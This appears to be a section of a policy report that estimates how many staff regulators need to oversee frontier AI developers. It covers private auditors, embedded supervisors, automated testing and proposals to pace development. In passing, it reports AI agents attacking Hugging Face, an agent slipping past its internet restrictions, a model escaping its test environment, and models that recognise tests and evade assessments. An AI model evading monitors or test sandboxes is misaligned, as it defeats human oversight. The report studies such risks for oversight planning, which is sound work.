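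## Private auditors, continuous supervision and automated testing

A regulator that can't keep up has alternatives to hiring more people for the same work. It can leave part of the checking to private auditors, assign a small team to each developer year-round, or automate some tasks. The number of public staff needed differs greatly among these options.

### Which audits public bodies should do themselves

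In delegated oversight, private auditors or the firm's own staff do checks that the regulator reviews. Stein and colleagues used their nine case studies to derive a rule for dividing the work, which has three steps:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If the risks are severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive, or the company's claims are costly to verify, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. The company may choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
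2. Decide who can do the audit efficiently. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits and none requires sensitive information.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, this means officials and experts they appoint should run the tests that concern national security or need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms can audit governance and security and run standard benchmarks. The public body would accredit these firms and set quality standards. The rule comes from existing regimes, so it mostly reflects how governments already divide such work and doesn't show which division works best.

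By the specialists' estimates given earlier, running the main tests on 30 models a year at minimum depth takes about 75 full-time staff. Having private firms run the benchmarks and test cybersecurity would save the regulator 2.7 person-months per model, or about seven of those posts. Most staff time goes on experts trying to draw out dangerous knowledge and on testing models with extra tools, and the rule generally keeps both tasks in the public sector.

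The saving is larger if auditors do all the tests while officials only judge the evidence and repeat a fifth of the work. Engineers rechecked the same share in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

| What public staff do | Staff at minimum depth (FTE) | Staff at moderate depth (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| All the tasks | 75 | 500 |
| The tasks that the rule keeps public | 66 | 245–445 |
| Judge the evidence and repeat a fifth of the tests | 23 | 125 |

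As before, the "minimum" column leaves out studies of users and society. The second row gives a range because the rule doesn't clearly assign those studies. At moderate depth they take 80 person-months per model, so how they are assigned changes the number of posts by 200.

Delegation doesn't reduce the total number of specialists needed. In the last row at minimum depth, private auditors would need about 62 people in addition to the regulator's 23, for a total of 85, compared with 75 without delegation.

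### Audit requirements and the White House accord

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and California will have a registry of auditors. Both create some work for officials, who have to read the audit reports and decide which auditors belong on the registry. If 15 developers each submitted one report a year and two officials spent two weeks on each, reading them would take 2,400 hours, or 1.6 FTE. Vetting the auditors and following up bad reports would add to that.

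The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. No uniform rules yet govern those evaluators, so a company can keep its pledge with either a thorough audit or a shallow one. Without public staff to read the results and compare companies, the government may not know which kind of audit a company had.

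### Speed, money and conflicts of interest

Private capacity can grow much faster than a public office. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to place outside evaluators inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide some of them. The AI Office's 38 proposed posts, by contrast, have to wait for the EU's 2027 budget.

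Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. Their combined spending would be about $400 million a year, roughly seven times the AI Office's reported budget. That would pay for about 1,000 people at the FDA's cost per post, although some of the money will presumably go to computing and software. Private firms can also offer higher salaries than the Commission's pay scales allow.

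The main objection is that the company under examination pays its own auditor. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though Anthropic thinks funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from government. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

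Non-profit evaluators avoid some of this. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. The field is so small that it may be hard to find anyone with the right skills and no such ties.

The shortage of auditors is probably the more immediate limit. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. METR has about 30 employees, half the number of private testers in the example above. If a regulator delegates testing before there are more auditors, it would mostly move its recruitment problem to organisations outside government and compete with them for the same people.

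### What assigned supervisors do

In continuous supervision, officials assigned to one firm have standing access to information and monitor the firm all year, not just when it releases a model or is suspected of a breach. In banking, where the practice is most developed, supervisors read daily, weekly and quarterly reports, meet managers regularly and ask how the firm reached particular decisions. A few times a year they examine one subject in depth, for instance by checking the data behind a claim that looks doubtful.

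In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Wills defines supervision by two powers. Supervisors can obtain unpublished information from the firm through internal documents, meetings and interviews with staff at any level. They can also choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product or revoking a licence. Wills proposes that the law forbid companies from training models above a compute threshold unless they accept supervision.

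The AI Office has no such standing access and must justify each formal request for information. Assigning an official to each developer would help the office build expertise but would not let that official sit in on meetings. Full supervision in the EU would probably need a new law.

The best-known precedents are in banking and nuclear power. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The nuclear regulator's resident inspectors have offices at the plants. Physical presence matters less in banking. Some regulators place staff at banks, while others, including those in the UK, generally work from their own offices. AI supervisors could also do most of their reading remotely, but they would probably need to visit the company to examine a model's internals, because keeping a copy elsewhere would give thieves another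 place to steal it from.

Supporters make several arguments for treating AI developers in the same way:

- A company can prepare for a fixed list of tests, but has more trouble preparing for questions it can't predict.
- AI companies are complicated, so an official who starts afresh with each case spends much of the time learning how the company works.
- Conditions can change quickly between scheduled inspections.
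- The most serious risks may appear inside a company long before it releases a model.

Events in 2026 support the last argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose earlier in development. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs of deception, adds that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

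Supervision is expensive, and Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends it only where it could achieve an aim that no other approach can, and where that aim matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion. It is also practical only for a small number of firms. If dozens of companies reached the most advanced level, a regulator could fully supervise only some of them and would have to use lighter checks for the rest.

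### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun a private version of this arrangement. After Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like" access. These evaluators cannot order changes, but their work provides the first figures on how many people it takes to monitor an AI developer from inside the company.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

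METR staff spent from 12 August to 29 October assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report. If six people had worked on it full-time, that one question at one company would have taken about 15 person-months. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions on risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator with only the published report could not judge that evidence, so it would need its own access to the evidence and staff to review it.

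OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. By early December the arrangements looked like this:

| Evaluator | Developer | Size and length | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments | Anthropic can remove some sensitive findings |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Not announced | Testing models and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
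| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models undermine human control | OpenAI must approve which employees they talk to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| METR | OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring | Covers one training run at first |
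| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not announced | Analysing models' internals during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The OpenAI arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

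In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from its original commitment. He also considers Goodfire's role close to contract work for OpenAI. A regulator could reasonably use findings from Apollo Research or Transluce, but it shouldn't count Goodfire's researchers as a substitute for inspectors.

Rules to protect trade secrets could also increase the number of people needed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators' staff from working at more than one developer at a time. METR would then need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams of six would take up about two-fifths of its staff, and it could place such teams at five companies at most, even if it did nothing else.

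### Staff per firm and number of firms

The number of supervisors follows from a short formula:

*supervisors needed = number of firms × staff per firm*

Six people is a reasonable low estimate of team size, since METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI both have six. The Federal Reserve's teams of 15 to 20 are a high estimate. The EU's systemic-risk rules may cover up to 15 companies, and plausibly five companies are developing the most capable models.

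| Staff per firm | 5 firms | 15 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 90 |
| 15–20 | 75–100 | 225–300 |

The AI Office's safety unit, with 38 people, could supervise five companies at the low figure, but it would have only eight people left for all its other work, including writing guidance, running large evaluations and preparing enforcement cases. It could not also assign one person to each of the other ten companies, because that would take 40 people in all.

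Six people may be too few for a public supervisor. Apollo Research's team will spend four months on one set of questions, which comes to only two FTE over a year. A supervisor would also have to follow security, incidents and governance. Because staff need time for holidays and training, each provides about 1,500 productive hours a year, so keeping six people at work through every 40-hour week takes about eight posts.

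Under this method, staffing depends on the number of companies instead of the number of models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028. If the same companies release them, the regulator could keep the same teams for a while, because a supervisor who already knows a company's tests and managers needs less time for each new model. But if a team's workload keeps growing, the team will gradually see a smaller share of what its company does.

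### Supervisors who grow too close to the firm

Supervisors who spend years with one company may start to see problems as its managers do, or treat it leniently in the hope of getting a job there. Wills thinks this danger is greatest when companies can pay much more than the government, as leading AI companies can. Much of a supervisor's work is also confidential, so outsiders are unlikely to notice if the supervisor becomes too lenient.

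Bank and nuclear regulators have developed several remedies, and most of them take staff time:

- **Rotation.** If 90 supervisors change companies every five years, 18 move each year. If each needs six months to learn about the new company, the regulator loses about nine FTE a year. Rotating every seven years would reduce the loss to about six.
- **Comparisons between firms.** A separate team examines one subject, such as protection against theft, at every company. This helps officials notice when a colleague has accepted a weak standard, but it needs people who aren't assigned to any firm.
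- **Waiting periods.** A rule that supervisors may not join a company they oversaw for several years removes one temptation. It would also put off some recruits who plan to return to industry.
- **Second opinions.** Another team or agency reviews the supervisors' decisions, which duplicates some of the work.

These costs are tolerable compared with the alternative. Private evaluators face the same temptations as government supervisors with fewer protections, since the company can approve the team, pay it or decline to renew the arrangement, although OpenAI's terms for its evaluators include conflict disclosures and waiting periods. When US savings banks suddenly lost their supervisors in the 1980s, they took far more risk, so a regulator shouldn't give up close supervision because some supervisors may become too friendly with the companies they oversee. The regulator should budget for a comparison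 team from the start, since the officials who have grown too close are the least likely to ask for one.

### How much time automated testing saves

Software already runs standard benchmarks with little human help. Automating these benchmarks completely would remove fewer than two of the 75 posts a regulator needs to run the main tests at minimum depth. A large cut in staff would have to come from AI agents that can search records, write test code and probe other models.

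The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion depended on such agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one researcher from another non-profit did the work and spent only six days at OpenAI. Even if all three had worked full-time from the day OpenAI identified its agents as the likely culprits until publication, they would have had about four person-months in total. Reading every message and file at a minute each would have taken more than twice that long.

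The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. With automation, three people could carry out the investigation, but they could not check everything the agents had read.

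OpenAI has published broader figures on its own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also depended on the kind of work:

| Task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
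|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure are estimates by OpenAI, which sells the agents, and come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). They cover AI research, which overlaps with a regulator's testing work but has less in common with questioning witnesses or preparing a fine.

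A success rate is not the same as the share of time saved, because someone has to find out which results are wrong. If a person redoes every failed task from the beginning, then:

*hours saved per task = success rate × hours the task takes a person − hours spent checking*

If an agent has a 46 per cent success rate on a three-hour task, using it saves about 53 minutes, or 29 per cent, when checking its work takes half an hour. The saving falls to 13 per cent if checking takes an hour, and the agent saves no time if checking takes longer than about an hour and 23 minutes. At the 79 per cent success rate for monitoring, the saving with half an hour of checking is nearly two hours.

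If agents saved 29 per cent of the time on both kinds of adversarial testing, the 75 posts needed at minimum depth would fall to about 60. This estimate uses an invented figure for checking time, which may be too low for results that concern weapons or could end up in court. TechRadar reports that work that agents appear to have finished can still need substantial correction.

A regulator that uses agents should also plan a computing budget along with its recruitment. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $450,000 over 188 working days. That is more than the FDA pays for a drug reviewer's post, though a regulator would probably use agents less heavily.

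Regulators still need people to decide what to test and what the results mean. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results about settings other than those tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more as testers move from one model to several agents working together. If an agent runs a hundred more tests, an official still has to judge whether they resemble the way people use the model. Regulators also need people to conduct interviews, since employees can point out problems investigators had not thought to look for. And a regulator has to decide whether it can trust an agent built on a model from the company it is examining.

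Developers use the same tools, so the material to review grows along with the ability to review it. People can keep their share of the work manageable by rechecking a random sample of what the agents have read. In the Hugging Face case, reading a tenth of the messages and files at a minute each would have taken about 117 hours, just under one person-month. If investigators had found that the agents missed very little in the sample, they could have relied on the agents for the rest and saved about eight person-months of reading.

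## Whether AI development should expand only as fast as safety practice matures

A regulator can recheck a sample of an auditor's or an AI agent's work only if competent people agree on what a correct result looks like. In much of AI safety, they don't yet agree. Safety practice matures as tests, standards and incident reporting become settled enough that competent inspectors would reach the same finding. Immature practice makes each case take longer, and it is one reason some researchers, politicians and AI executives want development to advance only as fast as safety practice does.

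### Why settled tests need fewer staff

Suppose a team needs 400 hours to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The method is new, and two competent teams would reach different conclusions on 40 per cent of models. The regulator therefore has two teams test every model and a third settle the disagreements, which takes an average of 400 × (1 + 1 + 0.4) = 960 hours per model.

Some years later the method is settled, and teams disagree about only 5 per cent of models. One team now tests each model, a second repeats a fifth of the tests, and a third settles any disagreement. The average time per model falls to 400 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.01) = 484 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how agreement can halve the hours per case even if each test takes just as long.

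Settled tests also allow a wider range of people to do the work. Junior staff can follow a written protocol while a specialist checks the unusual results. Private auditors can do more of the testing because rechecks of their work become more reliable.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply similar reasoning to the law. To enforce the principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", officials must decide what safety means for each model. If a rule instead tells developers to follow a particular test protocol, officials mostly check whether they followed it. Rules take less work to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet the formal requirements without attending to their purpose.

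Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They think the law should then probably become more specific over time. They assume that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules. They accept that people who reject these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

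Their sequence puts the hardest work first, when a regulator has the fewest experienced people. Writing detailed rules early would save staff time, but lawmakers might write the wrong thing into law. Caputo points out that the AI Act's duties for the most advanced AI apply to "models", although systems and agents may replace models as a major source of risk. Officials can quickly complete a checklist for an outdated danger, but they learn very little from it.

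### How settled the tests are now

One of the best-known measures of AI ability reached its limit in 2026. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It wrote in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already scored at least 16 hours, so METR could tell that the model was near or beyond the top of the scale, but not how far beyond. If a law had required developers to use those tasks, officials would have had to replace the rule just as the strongest models arrived.

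Testing itself has also become dangerous. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities after the summer's intrusions. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In one of the incidents behind that pause, an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports. A regulator that tests such agents needs additional staff hours to build and watch the test environment, and older estimates may not include them.

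Even a good test environment may give misleading results, because powerful models may evade assessments. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives this as a reason to improve testing. Researchers could check a suspicious result by studying what happens inside the model, but their methods are still limited.

Companies also lack a common measure of how capable their models are. OpenAI has proposed using other tests alongside perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Webtekno adds that OpenAI's supporting data come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

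Ordinary computer security is more mature. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The figure doesn't show how many problems remain, but it suggests that security staff have workable methods for finding them.

Safety practice is therefore least mature in the adversarial and behavioural tests that take up most of a regulator's time. The hours each case needs for those tests may still be rising, even if other tests are getting quicker.

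### How the coverage gap grows

Suppose a regulator's cases double every year, while better standards cut the hours per case by 20 per cent a year. The workload grows 2 × 0.8 = 1.6-fold a year, so staff must grow by 60 per cent a year to keep up. If staff grow by only 25 per cent a year, a regulator that starts with full coverage has this much left after three years:

*coverage = (1.25 ÷ 1.6)³ = 48 per cent*

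Full coverage is a generous starting point, because the AI Office's safety unit has only about half the staff it would need to test new models at minimum depth. If coverage started at about half, it would fall to about 24 per cent.

The next table keeps staff growth at 25 per cent a year and varies the other two assumptions. Case growth of 30 per cent matches Kumar and Manning's median forecast for new models above 10^25 FLOP between 2025 and 2028.

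| Change in hours per case each year | Coverage after three years if cases grow 30% a year | Coverage after three years if cases double every year |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 20% | 100%, with staff to spare | 48% |
| No change | 89% | 24% |
| Rise by 20% | 51% | 14% |

Over these ranges, the growth in cases affects coverage slightly more than the hours per case do. Moving from 30 per cent growth to doubling divides uncapped coverage, which can exceed 100 per cent, by 3.6, while moving from falling to rising hours divides coverage by 3.4. Staff growth matters less over a plausible range. Raising it from 16 per cent a year, close to the AI Office's recent pace, to 50 per cent would multiply coverage by about 2.2.

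Researchers have forecast growth in the number of models, and their median is well below a doubling each year, but nobody has measured the trend in hours per case. If cases grow by 30 per cent a year, hours per case need to fall by only 4 per cent a year for the regulator to keep up, so whether it falls behind depends on whether safety practice matures. If cases double each year, hours per case would have to fall by 37.5 per cent a year. A 30-person-month assessment would then have to shrink to about seven person-months in three years, which is roughly enough time to judge evidence that someone else has collected.

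The same arithmetic gives the fastest growth that a regulator could handle at full coverage:

*maximum growth in cases = growth in staff ÷ change in hours per case*

With staff growing by 25 per cent a year, the number of cases could grow by 56 per cent a year if the hours needed per case fell by 20 per cent, by 25 per cent if they stayed the same, and by only 4 per cent if they rose by 20 per cent. A law that tied development to oversight capacity would therefore not restrict the forecast growth in models if tests were maturing quickly, but would restrict it severely if tests were becoming harder.

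### Making progress conditional on safety

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. Amodei believes AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

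Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying current models. Amodei argues that another year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on safety. The goal is to let training continue while giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He and an open letter both call this "pacing the frontier".

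Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for US law. Diario TI describes what the law would require of the leading companies:

- They would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before its release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
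- A model much more capable than its predecessors could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set these levels, for which Amodei gives no figures.

The outline also includes embedded evaluators. Amodei prefers capability-based thresholds to limits on computing power, which he considers easier to get around, according to NDTV Profit.

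OpenAI published a similar but vaguer proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does.

A developer could meet such a condition with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development as well as deployment, so a company would have to explain why a model is safe enough before finishing it. This moves much of the work to the developer, but government staff still have to find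 the flaws in the argument. Feakins and colleagues call the debate about safety cases for advanced AI "nascent", so regulators could not rely on a settled template.

The coverage example supports making AI progress conditional on safety practice maturing. Regulators can't hire specialists quickly, and nobody knows how to make tests mature on schedule, so slower development may be the only way to close a large gap soon. Waiting for an accident before acting could also be too late. When the US sent supervisors back to the savings banks in 1986, the banks stopped taking extra risks but still had the bad loans. Similarly, a regulator can't recall a powerful model once thieves have copied it.

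#### The staff this would take

Conditions on development would initially give regulators more work. If officials assessed each model at the start of training, at first internal use and at release, five companies that each developed two frontier models a year would generate 30 assessments. Doing these at minimum depth would require up to 75 full-time staff. The assessments at the start of training would take less time because there would be no finished model to test.

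A longer waiting period also reduces the number of people who have to work at once. Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of its research on future models for 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. A regulator would need about 65 people to complete 30 person-months of testing in 14 days, about 15 to complete it in 60 days, or 10 in 90 days, assuming that the work can be divided evenly among them.

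#### Critics who want stricter limits

Some critics consider these conditions too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and to pause advanced development until the US has comprehensive federal rules.

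Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make the more fundamental objection that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one at a time would let companies carry on "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any plan that makes progress conditional on safety, because officials need fairly mature tests to decide whether a company has met the condition. When the tests are inconclusive, the regulator must either refuse permission or take the developer's word. Amodei's outline would be much stronger if it required the regulator to refuse permission in such cases.

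### Company promises to pause

Before 2026, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' voluntary policies included conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. One such policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, ties extra safeguards to levels of capability and risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development on its own whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may just let a less careful one take the lead. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause.

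Both leading companies later slowed down anyway. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the safety work is not ready.

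These pauses show that companies can stop work when they choose to, but regulators can't rely on them when planning. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI, and Webtekno found it unclear whether OpenAI's September pause was still in force at the end of November. The companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno.

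Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will support a binding version of its own ideas. According to Common Dreams, he objected that the company's lobbyists had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. In his second essay, Amodei promises to make binding legislation one of his top priorities and wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules. Anthropic's response to the next strong bill will be better evidence of whether it supports binding rules than Bullock's objection or Amodei's promise.

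### Expanding oversight without slowing development

A government could instead hire more people, pay for better tests and let development continue. This is compatible with the recommendations of Schuett and colleagues, who call for urgent growth in regulators' capacity but do not make the pace of development depend on it.

The main argument for funding more oversight before slowing development is that oversight is cheap, while delay could postpone medical advances that patients need. Employing 75 testers would cost $29 million a year, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer spends on computing. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is even partly right, many people would die because of a general delay of one year, so a government should try funding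 oversight first.

Safety practice can also grow quickly when a company funds it. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100, according to Diario TI. The planned addition alone is more than twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit. However, some of the people moving had led work on making models more capable, so the transfer may also slow development.

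This approach is weakest in the next year or two. Even if lawmakers approved the money immediately, recruitment and training would take months, and three years of staff growth at 25 per cent would still leave the regulator in the example with less than half the coverage it needs. The plan is sensible if the most dangerous models are several years away, but risky if Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is about right.

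### The case against limits

Opponents argue that a country that limits its own developers may fall behind. President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an article by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. China's *Global Times* has called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If neither government wants an agreement, a US limit would restrain only the companies that the US can already supervise. Amodei shares part of this concern and considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

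An international agreement would also be hard to police. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei warned a country could secretly develop or deploy a powerful system and shift the balance of power. Inspectors would have to find undeclared training runs, and missing one would put the countries that complied at a disadvantage.

Other critics worry about who would gain power from limits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who could shut it down. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's plan partly addresses this concern by exempting smaller companies, but a newcomer would face the full rules once it grew too large for the exemption.

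Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries instead about the companies' power. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it. His argument supports public regulation, so it is a stronger objection to voluntary pacing than to legal limits.

Le Pogam's concern is a good reason to restrict how officials use their powers. Lawmakers could require published reasons for each refusal, a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a court. Each safeguard would take staff time, and a deadline could push an understaffed regulator to approve models it hadn't properly examined. But the objection doesn't show that the power is unnecessary, and regulators already have similar powers over aircraft and medicines.

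### Where the facts are in dispute

Much of the argument depends on how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker, but the company could produce much more code without making discoveries much faster. Amodei says that AI can't yet build its own successor without people, but may be able to soon. The companies hold most of the detailed evidence, and when METR studied this question, Anthropic removed much of what METR found most informative. Governments therefore have good reason to demand the data before they decide how long a waiting period should be.

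People also disagree about how much of a lead the US could give up. Amodei estimates that US companies are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger. Epoch AI estimates that openly released models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which is close to Amodei's lower figure, though the estimate isn't limited to Chinese models.

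If US companies released two new generations a year and waited 60 to 90 days each time, they would lose four to six months a year. A lead of 6 to 12 months would then last between one and three years. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present pace, but Amodei wants to slow them with tighter controls on chip exports.

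It is just as uncertain whether American rivals would slow down together. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay, but Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he feared competitors would not coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk expects companies to hold back some releases but doubts that research will slow. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. These events suggest that voluntary coordination is weak. Amodei still wants companies to agree on standards while lawmakers work, because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

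The least studied question is how much safer AI would become with extra time. The incidents of 2026 gave researchers plenty to examine, which supports Amodei's view that researchers can learn from current models. But some dangers may appear only in more capable models, in which case a delay would postpone both the risk and the chance to learn from it. Anthropic could provide some evidence when its six-week delay ends. If it let outside evaluators run the same tests before and after the delay, they could see how much its security and monitoring had improved.
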